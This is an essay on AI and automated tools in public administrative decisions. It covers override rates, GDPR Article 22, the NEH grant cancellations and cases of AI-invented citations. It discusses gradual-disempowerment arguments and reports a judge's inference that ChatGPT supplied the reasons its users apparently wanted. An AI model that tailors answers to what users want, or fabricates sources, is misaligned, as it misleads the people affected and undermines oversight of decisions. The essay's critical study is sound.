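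Finally, staff may lose the time or the skill to decide without the tool. If reading the payroll data takes twenty minutes per case, checking 10,000 recommended refusals a year takes about 3,300 hours, or two full-time officials. An agency that budgets three minutes per case allows for only 500 hours, and that budget determines how much checking happens, whatever the manual tells officials to do. Skill may disappear more slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in human abilities as soon as they expect machines to take over a task, which makes the takeover more likely. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, extends the argument: institutions treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck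 and delegate more, people lose their abilities, and eventually nobody can contest the results. Both papers reason from incentives and do not measure whether officials have lost skills. But an agency could plausibly recruit officials who have only ever approved recommendations, and then have nobody who can assess income by hand when a court rules against the software.

### Whether the steps add up

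Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small, sensible delegations to AI, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

On their account, institutions serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and institutions depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police. The second reason is easy to miss because every state so far has depended on people in this way. The nearest comparison is a "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue, needs less from its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. A state that ran on AI labour and taxed AI profits would need its citizens even less, and it would also lose the officials and soldiers who can refuse an order. Each agency would adopt AI for its own reasons, such as cost, speed or consistency. The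 economy, culture and the state would not reliably correct one another, because a company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying against rules that protect them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which citizens might still vote and politicians would ostensibly decide, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the law already is. Oversight boards might also survive, but the systems they oversee would be so complex that any review would depend on more AI. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of human influence could become irreversible, an outcome they count as an existential catastrophe.

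People can depend on a machine without losing power to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, holds that deferring to AI is not always a problem and is not in itself a sign of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that individually reasonable delegations can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. But it reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. By that standard, the housing agency is far from permanent disempowerment as long as parliament can withdraw the software and pay for more officials.

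*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, disputes the mechanism. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what people want, or end with a few people holding power over the rest. The notes doubt that the leaders of a powerful state would lose control if truthful AI advisers could warn them. They also question whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since an aligned system might be more competent and less selfish than the people it replaced. They add that because the process is slow, people could respond to problems as they appeared. One of the paper's authors answers part of this in a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. The commenter suggests, without being certain, that even if everyone had a perfectly faithful AI representative,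 the representatives might be unable to solve collective action problems such as an arms race.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that feedback in the gradual scenarios only makes things worse. In these scenarios, people drift towards catastrophe without organising against it, although the history of technology is full of conflict and reversals. He thinks this makes the scenarios technologically deterministic, and therefore unlikely to unfold as described.

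These replies weaken the claim that all of humanity will lose control, but they do much less to reassure someone who cares about democratic review. If a small group of officials and executives kept power through systems that nobody else could examine, humans would still be in charge, but most citizens would face the uncontrolled power that Pettit calls domination. Responding to problems as they appear also requires somebody to notice them, and a wrong refusal looks like a right one until someone checks. Jedlička's point about resistance is stronger, because credit applicants and drivers in Europe have already persuaded courts and regulators to intervene, and the warehouse worker won her appeal. Whether such resistance is enough depends partly on whether reviewers can tell when advice has become a decision.

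### Testing what the output changed

To find where the binding choice is made, a reviewer can ask whether the outcome would have been different without the AI's output, and how often officials depart from that output.

The first question may be easy to answer in a single case. An official who had opened the warehouse worker's payroll data would have seen the entry marked "arrears" and awarded the supplement, so the output changed the decision. A claimant who earned three times the limit would have lost with or without it. To answer the question across a caseload, the agency can give a random sample of files to officials who cannot see the recommendation and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who can. For a fraud score, the sample must include claims below the threshold, or it will omit people who were not investigated because of their score.

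Counting is enough to answer the second question. The housing agency's system recommends 10,000 refusals a year, of which 600 are wrong. Suppose officials override 60 of the wrong refusals and none of the 9,400 correct ones. They catch 10 per cent of the mistakes and sign the other 540. Their review cuts the error rate among refusals from 6 per cent to about 5.4 per cent. The overall override rate is 60 in 10,000, or 0.6 per cent.

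An auditor will usually see only a sample. If she draws 300 cases at random and finds no overrides, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true override rate is below about 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent the chance of finding none would be just under 5 per cent (0.99^300). When a sample contains no overrides, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. With only 30 cases, she could say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 10 per cent. At the housing agency, where the true rate is 0.6 per cent, about one in six random samples of 300 would contain no overrides.

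These officials may be rubber-stamping, but the override rate alone does not prove it, because a careful office with a much better system would have the same rate.

| | Inattentive officials, weaker system | Careful officials, better system |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 600 | 60 |
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Wrong refusals signed | 540 | 0 |

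A low override rate may have other innocent explanations. The agency may send only simple claims through the system. Officials may correct the data before the software runs, so their disagreement never appears as an override. A high rate does not prove good work either, since officials who distrust the system may be overruling it when it is right.

To tell the two offices apart, the auditor has to reopen the files. If she checks 300 of the first office's signed refusals against the payroll data, she should find about 16 that are wrong, which suggests about 540 mistakes among the 9,940 refusals the office issued. Officials caught another 60, so their catch rate is around 10 per cent. In the second office she should find no mistakes. At twenty minutes a file, the check takes her perhaps a hundred hours. That is much longer than counting clicks would take, but it is worthwhile when 540 households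 are going without the supplement.

### How the law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which succeeded the 1995 rule on automated decisions, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public agencies because it allows a parliament to permit decisions that the article would otherwise forbid.

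The word "solely" seems to let almost any agency escape the rule by adding a human at the end. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions. The regional data-protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so the woman went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

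The court in Luxembourg found that the score met each condition of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA had produced the score automatically. The score affected the woman significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court, a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The score itself was therefore an automated decision, even though somebody at the bank might have signed the refusal.

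The CJEU looked past the bank's formal decision to SCHUFA's score because the applicant would otherwise have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law forum, notes that whether a score can count as a decision was the less obvious point, and that the court settled it by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behaved.

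That description amounts to a low override rate. The court's test was how far the score determined the result, so it did not have to show that bank staff were carelessly rubber-stamping scores, which is difficult to prove. The test would apply equally to a careful bank that nearly always agreed with SCHUFA. However, the judgment gives no figure for "strongly".

Officials at the housing agency follow 99.4 per cent of recommended refusals, which looks much like "almost all cases". If a contractor supplied the recommendations and kept its method secret, the worker could argue that her case closely resembled SCHUFA. The comparison would be weaker if the agency ran its own system, because the court stressed the gap in legal protection that arises when one organisation scores and another decides. Even if she won the point, parliament could authorise the system by statute. That statute would have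 to let her obtain human intervention, give her side and challenge the decision. The agency would also have to comply with the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C sets out the safeguards. From 5 February 2026, people must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention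 and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement.

So a British agency generally has more freedom to automate than a German one, but it has to offer human review afterwards. The line between automated and human decisions still depends on the word "meaningful". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils that describes the position before the new articles took effect, says human review must be more than "a token gesture". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the rules, updated its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), in March 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the draft leaves out systems that only apply rules set by humans, such as accepting or declining payment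 cards by type. It is unclear whether an income calculator falls into this group. If it does, an agency could automatically refuse thousands of people under a badly coded rule and owe them none of the new safeguards.

Regulators have used the EU version to penalize decisions made without any human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros for the way it cut off drivers' accounts. The French authority, the CNIL, received the original complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and it sets out the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which stopped the drivers from earning.

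Uber disputes much of this. According to Reuters's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever having automated permanent removals, describes the fraud suspensions as usually brief, and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, but the authority calculated the fine from Uber's 2025 turnover and set it at almost 2 per cent of that figure, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed, so neither the findings nor the sum is final. Uber is a company, not a public authority, but the same article of the law binds both.

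### When a human has signed

The Uber dispute is about whether a human took part, which a court can settle from Uber's files. Somebody always takes part at the housing agency, but it is harder to determine whether their involvement affects the decision enough.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, the legal writer Samiul Huq (2026; not Aziz Huq, who criticised the right to a human decision) explains the resulting gap in British law, where the Article 22C safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the outcome. He argues that an older English duty on officials to inquire before they decide can fill part of this gap.

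If the invented agency's officials had never overridden a recommendation, a claimant could argue that their involvement was meaningless and that she was entitled to the safeguards. Because they did override 60, the agency can produce those files as evidence of real review. The 540 people whose mistakes nobody caught may then have fewer rights because officials paid attention to somebody else's claim. The sensible test is whether involvement was meaningful in the particular decision, and in the warehouse worker's case it was not. But she cannot learn from her letter that nobody opened the payroll data, and she would have to discover this before she could claim the rights that might have helped her discover it. An agency also has a reason to add a quick human check whether or not it catches mistakes, since the check may take its decisions outside the safeguards.

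In the EU, the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling limits this tactic where officials draw strongly on a score. British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it. An article in the National Law Review on the Uber fine advises companies that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to satisfy Article 22. It suggests asking whether the reviewer had enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. Those questions are better than asking whether a human was present, but they do not cover an official who reviews a file properly and still gives the score too much weight.

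The EU's AI Act covers some of these cases because it regulates systems according to their purpose. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, and a system on the list can be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision, as the National Law Review notes about recruiting and assessing employees. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and certain uses in policing, migration and the courts. The housing agency's system would therefore probably qualify whether its officials overrode 60 recommendations or none. The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand and question its output, and disregard or reverse it.

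A system on the Act's high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only prepares material for an assessment and does not materially influence the outcome. The supplier makes that judgement first. This exemption resembles the American "principal basis" test and creates the same temptation to describe an influential tool as a minor one, but the Act sets a firmer limit by never exempting a system that profiles people. A tool that summarises claimants' files might still qualify. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by humans, so a European system like Robodebt could fall outside the Act.

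The high-risk duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original Act provided. Until then, if an official in the EU signs a refusal after only a glance, the claimant has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling, if the facts fit, and otherwise on her country's ordinary administrative law.

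## A worked case from the United States

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums, universities and other recipients got emailed letters cancelling their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history and literature. Each letter carried the typed signature of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but two men from another part of the government had picked the grants and sent the letters. One of them had used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling. McDonald later testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used.

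Grant holders sued in May 2025, with the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly associations, as lead plaintiff. On 7 May 2026 McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled in their favour in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. "Summary judgment" means that she decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered.

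### Three weeks from first meeting to termination

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each award made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with those subjects, but cancelled none at this stage.

On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit the president had set up inside his executive office. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for what he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and filed the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March he and Cavanaugh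 received the staff ratings.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated N/A. There were 1,162 of them, according to ACLS's *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which gives the grant holders' side. He put each short description from the spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh never opened the applications or the expert reviews behind the awards.

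Without a definition, the words "at all" covered almost anything. ChatGPT returned "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the digitising of old tapes of the Boston Pops orchestra. Its stated reason for the last was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion.

McMahon wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them. She based this inference on how poor the explanations were. Nobody tested it, for example by running the same descriptions with a definition of DEI or a neutral question and comparing the results. Neither the staff nor ChatGPT flagged about 400 of the grants for DEI, so the tool did not return "Yes" every time. The breadth of the question may explain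 many of the "Yes" answers it did return.

Fox merged the two sets of results. According to ACLS, he entered "Yes" for every grant that staff had flagged, so a project rated low for DEI now looked the same as one rated high. For the others, he copied ChatGPT's sentence verbatim into the "DEI Rationale" column. The merged list had 1,057 grants marked as DEI. Nobody told McDonald, who received the list, where the sentences had come from.

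Most of the 400 unflagged grants were cancelled too. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed that awards made under President Biden were wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling grants where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation and about 40 were kept, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Fox sent most of the cancellation letters on 2 April, three weeks after the first meeting.

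### How the process stayed hidden

The letters gave recipients very little to dispute. Fox had drafted them with a DOGE lawyer, and the version that McMahon reproduces lists several grounds: the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, the recipient had materially failed to comply with its terms, and the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. DOGE had made no finding that any recipient had broken the terms. The letter does not mention DOGE, ChatGPT, or DEI, which was the actual reason in most cases. Anyone with an urgent question was to write to McDonald.

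In Caputo's terms, a recipient could not find out why the decision had come out as it did or who was responsible for it. The letter misled recipients about who had decided, whereas an unsigned one would at least have led them to ask. Even people inside the agency learned what had happened only afterwards. The chief information officer told one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

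At first the lawsuit succeeded only in part. In 2025 McMahon issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the terminations and stopped the government from committing the money elsewhere. She thought the grant holders would probably prove that the government had discriminated against their viewpoints. But she did not think they had yet shown that DOGE had probably acted without authority. Outsiders could see the motive in the president's public orders, but not who had chosen which grants to terminate.

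The government then produced the administrative record, which should contain everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. It consisted of 27 documents, all generated by NEH. None showed what criteria anyone had used to select grants or who had applied them, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. A judge who accepted this record would have reviewed a decision by McDonald based on grounds that nobody had used.

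On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that the 27 documents were not the whole record and that she could not properly review the decision without the rest. She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the grant holders to seek further evidence. About 3,700 more documents followed, and in January 2026 lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and another senior NEH official, Adam Wolfson, under oath. The new documents and testimony revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. ACLS (2026) has published the transcripts, videos and main exhibits. The judge found that the court had been falsely assured that the first record was complete, and that the government had not searched for documents in good faith.

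It was partly luck that any evidence survived. Fox had worked in ordinary spreadsheets, and on 3 April he emailed his keyword list from one government account to another under the subject line "Crazy grants". But he, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used the messaging app Signal, which had automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon criticised this but refused to impose sanctions, because the grant holders had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone lost them in order to keep them out of court. That reasoning works only when enough other evidence survives. If Fox had kept his prompt and its results in a chat that expired, the grant holders might never have learned that ChatGPT was involved, and would have had much less evidence of who had really decided. A duty to preserve such material would make review less dependent on officials' habits.

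### Whose decision it was

Congress gave the power to make NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of 26 private citizens before approving an application. McMahon acknowledged that those rules cover awarding grants, not ending them. But when recipients fail to do what they were paid for, the statute again leaves the judgement to the chairperson, one recipient at a time. It gives DOGE no role. McMahon held that DOGE's choice of which grants to end was *ultra vires* (beyond its legal power), and that the president could not fix this with an executive order, because an order can only direct the use of existing authority.

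The government replied that McDonald had made the decision and DOGE had merely advised him. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". The argument deserves some weight, because an official can take bad advice under pressure and still be the person who decides, and courts would cause chaos if they questioned who had really made every signed decision. But McDonald had written at the time that the decision was Fox's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the chairman's recommendation, and McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. The judge called his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

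The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. Fox described its answers as an "intermediary step". McMahon found that the classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes, because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. She added that neither Fox nor the government's lawyers had identified a case in which he disagreed with a "Yes" and left the grant alone.

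ChatGPT's answers were not accurate enough to explain the lack of overrides. When lawyers showed McDonald some of its rationales, he agreed that they identified nothing to do with DEI. One rationale was that a project to digitise historical anatomy books with liftable flaps promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

Fox, on the other hand, defended several of the answers. He said a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". According to ACLS, he believed that a grant about any specific minority group was DEI. The case is a poor example of a machine gaining power, because the president's orders set the aim, and Fox had a list of unwanted subjects before he met anyone at the agency, wrote the question himself, and agreed with many of the answers.

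ChatGPT also seems to have had less influence than its place in the process implies. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT meant the grant would be cut. But a "No" seldom saved a grant. Only about 40 of the 400 to 460 grants without a DEI mark survived, or roughly one in ten. If the 1,057 marked grants had survived at the same rate, more than 900 would still have been cut. This is a crude estimate, because the survivors were not a random selection. McDonald and Wolfson could recommend sparing only grants about the American Revolution, or those whose loss would reflect badly on the administration. Still, it implies that for most of the marked grants, ChatGPT's output gave DOGE a reason for cuts it would have made anyway.

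Using ChatGPT made it very hard to see who was responsible, because the rationale column looked like the work of somebody who had considered each project. McDonald, who had also been the agency's general counsel, disputed the rationales in his email of 1 April without knowing that no person had written them. He testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate way to choose grants for termination. He could have raised that objection in March if anyone had told him AI was being used.

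### The constitutional rulings

The First Amendment prevents the government from penalising private speech for its viewpoint. The government did not deny cancelling grants because of their perceived connection with DEI. It argued that it has no duty to pay for every kind of speech and that a new administration may set new priorities. The first argument has good support in Supreme Court decisions, which have allowed Congress to withhold a tax subsidy from lobbying and to fund family planning while excluding abortion.

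McMahon answered that in those cases Congress had set the limits itself. Here, Congress had told NEH to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities, and DOGE had treated the same subjects as grounds for cancellation. She accepted that an administration can prefer other projects in future, but held that it cannot take back existing grants because it dislikes the ideas in them. She also held that cancelling grants for their association with the Biden administration was unlawful discrimination based on political association.

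The cancellations were illegal because of the government's reason for them, whether or not ChatGPT had classified each project correctly. A grant for a book about racism and a grant for the Boston Pops tapes were equally protected. A more accurate model would have produced a more sensible list, but the cancellations would still have been illegal.

The outputs matter more to the ruling on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases the rationale showed that ChatGPT had classified a grant as DEI solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected characteristic. For example, it returned "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and "No" for one about war literature with veterans in West Texas. Fox admitted that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

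The government denied that it had classified grants by protected characteristics, so it claimed that it needed only a rational basis for the terminations, such as rewarding merit or reducing waste. The judge held that racial and religious classifications require a far stronger justification, and that these would fail even the rational-basis test because nobody at DOGE had compared the merit of any projects. A higher court might hesitate to treat the labels as racial or religious classifications, because they mostly described what a project was about. A historian of any race, for example, can hold a grant to study Chinese American soldiers.

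McMahon did not decide whether the method was unreasonable. The grant holders had also claimed that cancelling awards in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind most challenges to federal agencies. That claim would have let a court consider whether a one-line prompt with an undefined term is an acceptable way to sort grants. McMahon set it aside because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear it, and because winning on it would have gained the grant holders nothing more. The case therefore sets no general rule about AI in public decisions. An agency with clear authority and a lawful criterion could use a similar prompt and argue that the ruling has little relevance. A district court's decision also does not bind other judges.

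### Remedy and appeal

The grant holders asked the court to declare the terminations unlawful and bar their enforcement. McMahon held that DOGE's choice of grants had no legal effect. She also found a class action appropriate for recipients outside the scholarly associations that had sued separately, since the same people had used the same process on all their grants. A thousand separate hearings on whether each project was really "DEI" would have been irrelevant, because DOGE cancelled the grants whether or not the label was right.

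A declaration does not in itself get anyone paid, and the judge accepted that forcing the government to hand over particular sums might require a separate suit in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court for money claims against the United States. The lost time cannot be recovered either. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 to write about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in stolen antiquities. According to her complaint, NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to do it. Her grant was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

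Appeals from this court go to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, where the government's most promising argument is probably that the grant holders sued in the wrong court. The Tucker Act sends large contract claims against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, and the government says that a dispute over a cancelled grant is in substance a contract claim. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that tend to support this argument. In the second, which concerned medical research grants, Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote to let the terminations stand temporarily, reasoning that the district court probably lacked jurisdiction over them.

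McMahon distinguished both orders because, in her view, they dealt with claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, while the claims before her rested on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of any authority. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear those claims or issue the kind of order the grant holders wanted, so if the government were right, there might be no court that could hear them. That is a strong objection to the government's position, but the Supreme Court had not settled the question when she ruled. If a higher court sided with the government, the evidence about who chose the grants would remain public. But the recipients would have to start again in the Court of Federal Claims, which could award them money for a broken agreement but could not rule on whether DOGE had any right to make the decision.

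## Settling who may decide and who answers for it

The letters cancelling the humanities grants had no legal effect because Congress had given the decision to the agency's chairperson, and other people had made it. This follows from a rule much older than computers, *delegatus non potest delegare*, which says that someone who holds a delegated power cannot hand it on unless the statute allows it. A legislature that gives a decision to a named office can summon the officeholder and demand an explanation, but this would achieve little if the officeholder could let anyone else decide.

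No agency head can decide a million claims alone, so most statutes allow some delegation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes a typical chain of authority, each link of which a reviewer can check. The tax statute lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest on unpaid tax. The Commissioner delegated that power to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer had authority to use it in the deputy's name.

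Software cannot be a link in this chain, because nobody can summon it. Officials may use it for help, as they use a calculator, but it is often hard to tell whether they have handed it the decision. The Canadian law firm Torkin Manes argues that the old rule could restrain adjudicators who let language models draft their decisions, and cites a recent Quebec Superior Court ruling, *AQHIQ c. Santé Québec*. But the firm also calls the rule rare in practice, and courts have more often asked whether anyone made a decision at all, or whether anyone thought about it.

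### A letter that nobody had read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. An officer in Hobart spoke to both men and meant to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay the tax while the officer considered the interest request. He typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter and sent it from another location. He never read the letter, and according to Accountants Daily, the system did not let him change the wording or the interest calculation.

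According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43, a payout figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. In May 2016 the tax office cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in 2014 and could not decide again.

All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant what Pintarich took it to mean, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision needs both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest, so the majority found that there was no decision about interest, despite the letter's wording.

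Justice Kerr dissented, and would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He reasoned that an official who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it unread has still made a decision, and that the same should hold when the text comes from a template. The majority expected such mismatches to be rare, but Kerr doubted it because people and automated systems increasingly make decisions together. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Tax Institute, 2018).

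Under the majority's test, if a language model drafts an award of benefit and an official sends it unread, the agency might later disown it. If a system refuses a claim without anyone considering it, the claimant could argue that nobody has refused her, but her claim would then be undecided and she might have nothing to appeal. Huggins (2021), in *Addressing Disconnection*, describes a gap between a legal idea of a decision that assumes a human mind and systems that often operate without one. She thinks this gap limits judicial review.

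The majority called the facts unusual and accepted that its test might not suit every issue, so the ruling does not establish that a machine can never decide. Kerr's approach is still better for review, because if the letter counts as a decision, the person affected has something to challenge and the agency cannot benefit from its own inattention. His approach would not bind an agency to every mistake, since an agency can sometimes treat an earlier decision as legally void because of a serious error. The tax office chose not to argue this.

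### A refusal that cited an invented circular

The Supreme Court of Israel's *Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026) arose from a dispute over school transport. A boy in special education spends eight days of every fourteen with his mother and six with his father. The father asked the city of Ramat Gan to provide transport to school from his home as well. The city agreed, then reversed its decision. When the father's lawyer asked again in April 2025, the city refused, quoting three sections of an Education Ministry circular about children of separated parents. The lawyer could not find the circular and asked the ministry, which had no knowledge of it.

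The letter also cited three court rulings. Vice President Sohlberg looked up two of them and found that they did not contain what the city claimed. The father sued, and in the settlement the boy got his transport as a concession rather than a right. When the father then asked for his legal costs, the city quoted a Supreme Court judgment that does not exist. Even after Sohlberg had asked specifically about AI, the city cited a real case for a holding that the case did not contain. The city's lawyer blamed interns, and Sohlberg replied that the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it.

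The court inferred from these errors that the city had used AI, and ordered it to pay 30,000 shekels, or about $9,600 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Israeli Supreme Court Punishes Municipality’s Reckless Use of AI*). Sohlberg treated the letter to the father as worse than the court filings. In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyer or the judge will probably notice an invented source, but someone who gets an official letter full of references will usually believe it. People with the least knowledge and money are the least likely to find out that a reference is invented. In the Supreme Court of Israel's view, officials may draft with AI but must check both the decision and the reasons. A decision that relies on AI blindly will generally be arbitrary, because nobody has considered the case.

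Sohlberg also reasoned that because few such letters reach a court, courts should review those that do more strictly and grant larger remedies. A rough calculation supports him. If one bad letter in a hundred led to an order of this size, each bad letter would cost the city an average of 300 shekels, which may be less than paying someone to check it.

Justice Kanfi-Steinitz agreed with the result but suggested, in the Supreme Court of Israel's third opinion in the case, that an authority that lets an AI tool make a decision may have delegated its power unlawfully, even if a human formally signs off. She also observed that the father might never have discovered the fault if the letter had given no detail. The false references made the refusal look sound, but his lawyer could check them.

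These remarks carry less legal weight than they may seem to, because the appeal was only about costs. The lawyers' commentary *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (law.co.il, 2026) lists transparency among the new duties, but Sohlberg said only that there may be logic in requiring agencies to disclose their use of AI. The duty to file accurate court papers was already well established, as the Supreme Court of Israel stressed when explaining why its patience had run out.

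The Australian and Israeli courts answered different questions, but in both cases an agency had sent a letter containing claims that nobody at the agency had considered. This helped the Australian agency, because there was no decision to hold it to, but it was the Israeli agency's main fault.

### Statutes that let a computer decide

A legislature can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by enacting a *deeming clause*, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named office. Kerr mentioned one in Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. Such a clause removes the need for a mental process and identifies who must answer for the result, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the result or that the method is lawful. Australia's social security statute already had such a clause when Robodebt began, and the scheme was still unlawful.

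Legislatures differ over which decisions a computer may make. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if another law authorises it and the decision leaves no discretion or room for evaluation. New Zealand passed a law in May 2026 that widens the automation of benefit decisions. The New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) promises to use automation where decisions are "straightforward and do not require discretion". The Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026) objects that the law covers "any and all decisions on benefits". Both could be accurate, since a minister can promise to use only part of a wide power. A limit in the statute protects claimants better than a promise in a press release, which a later minister need not keep.

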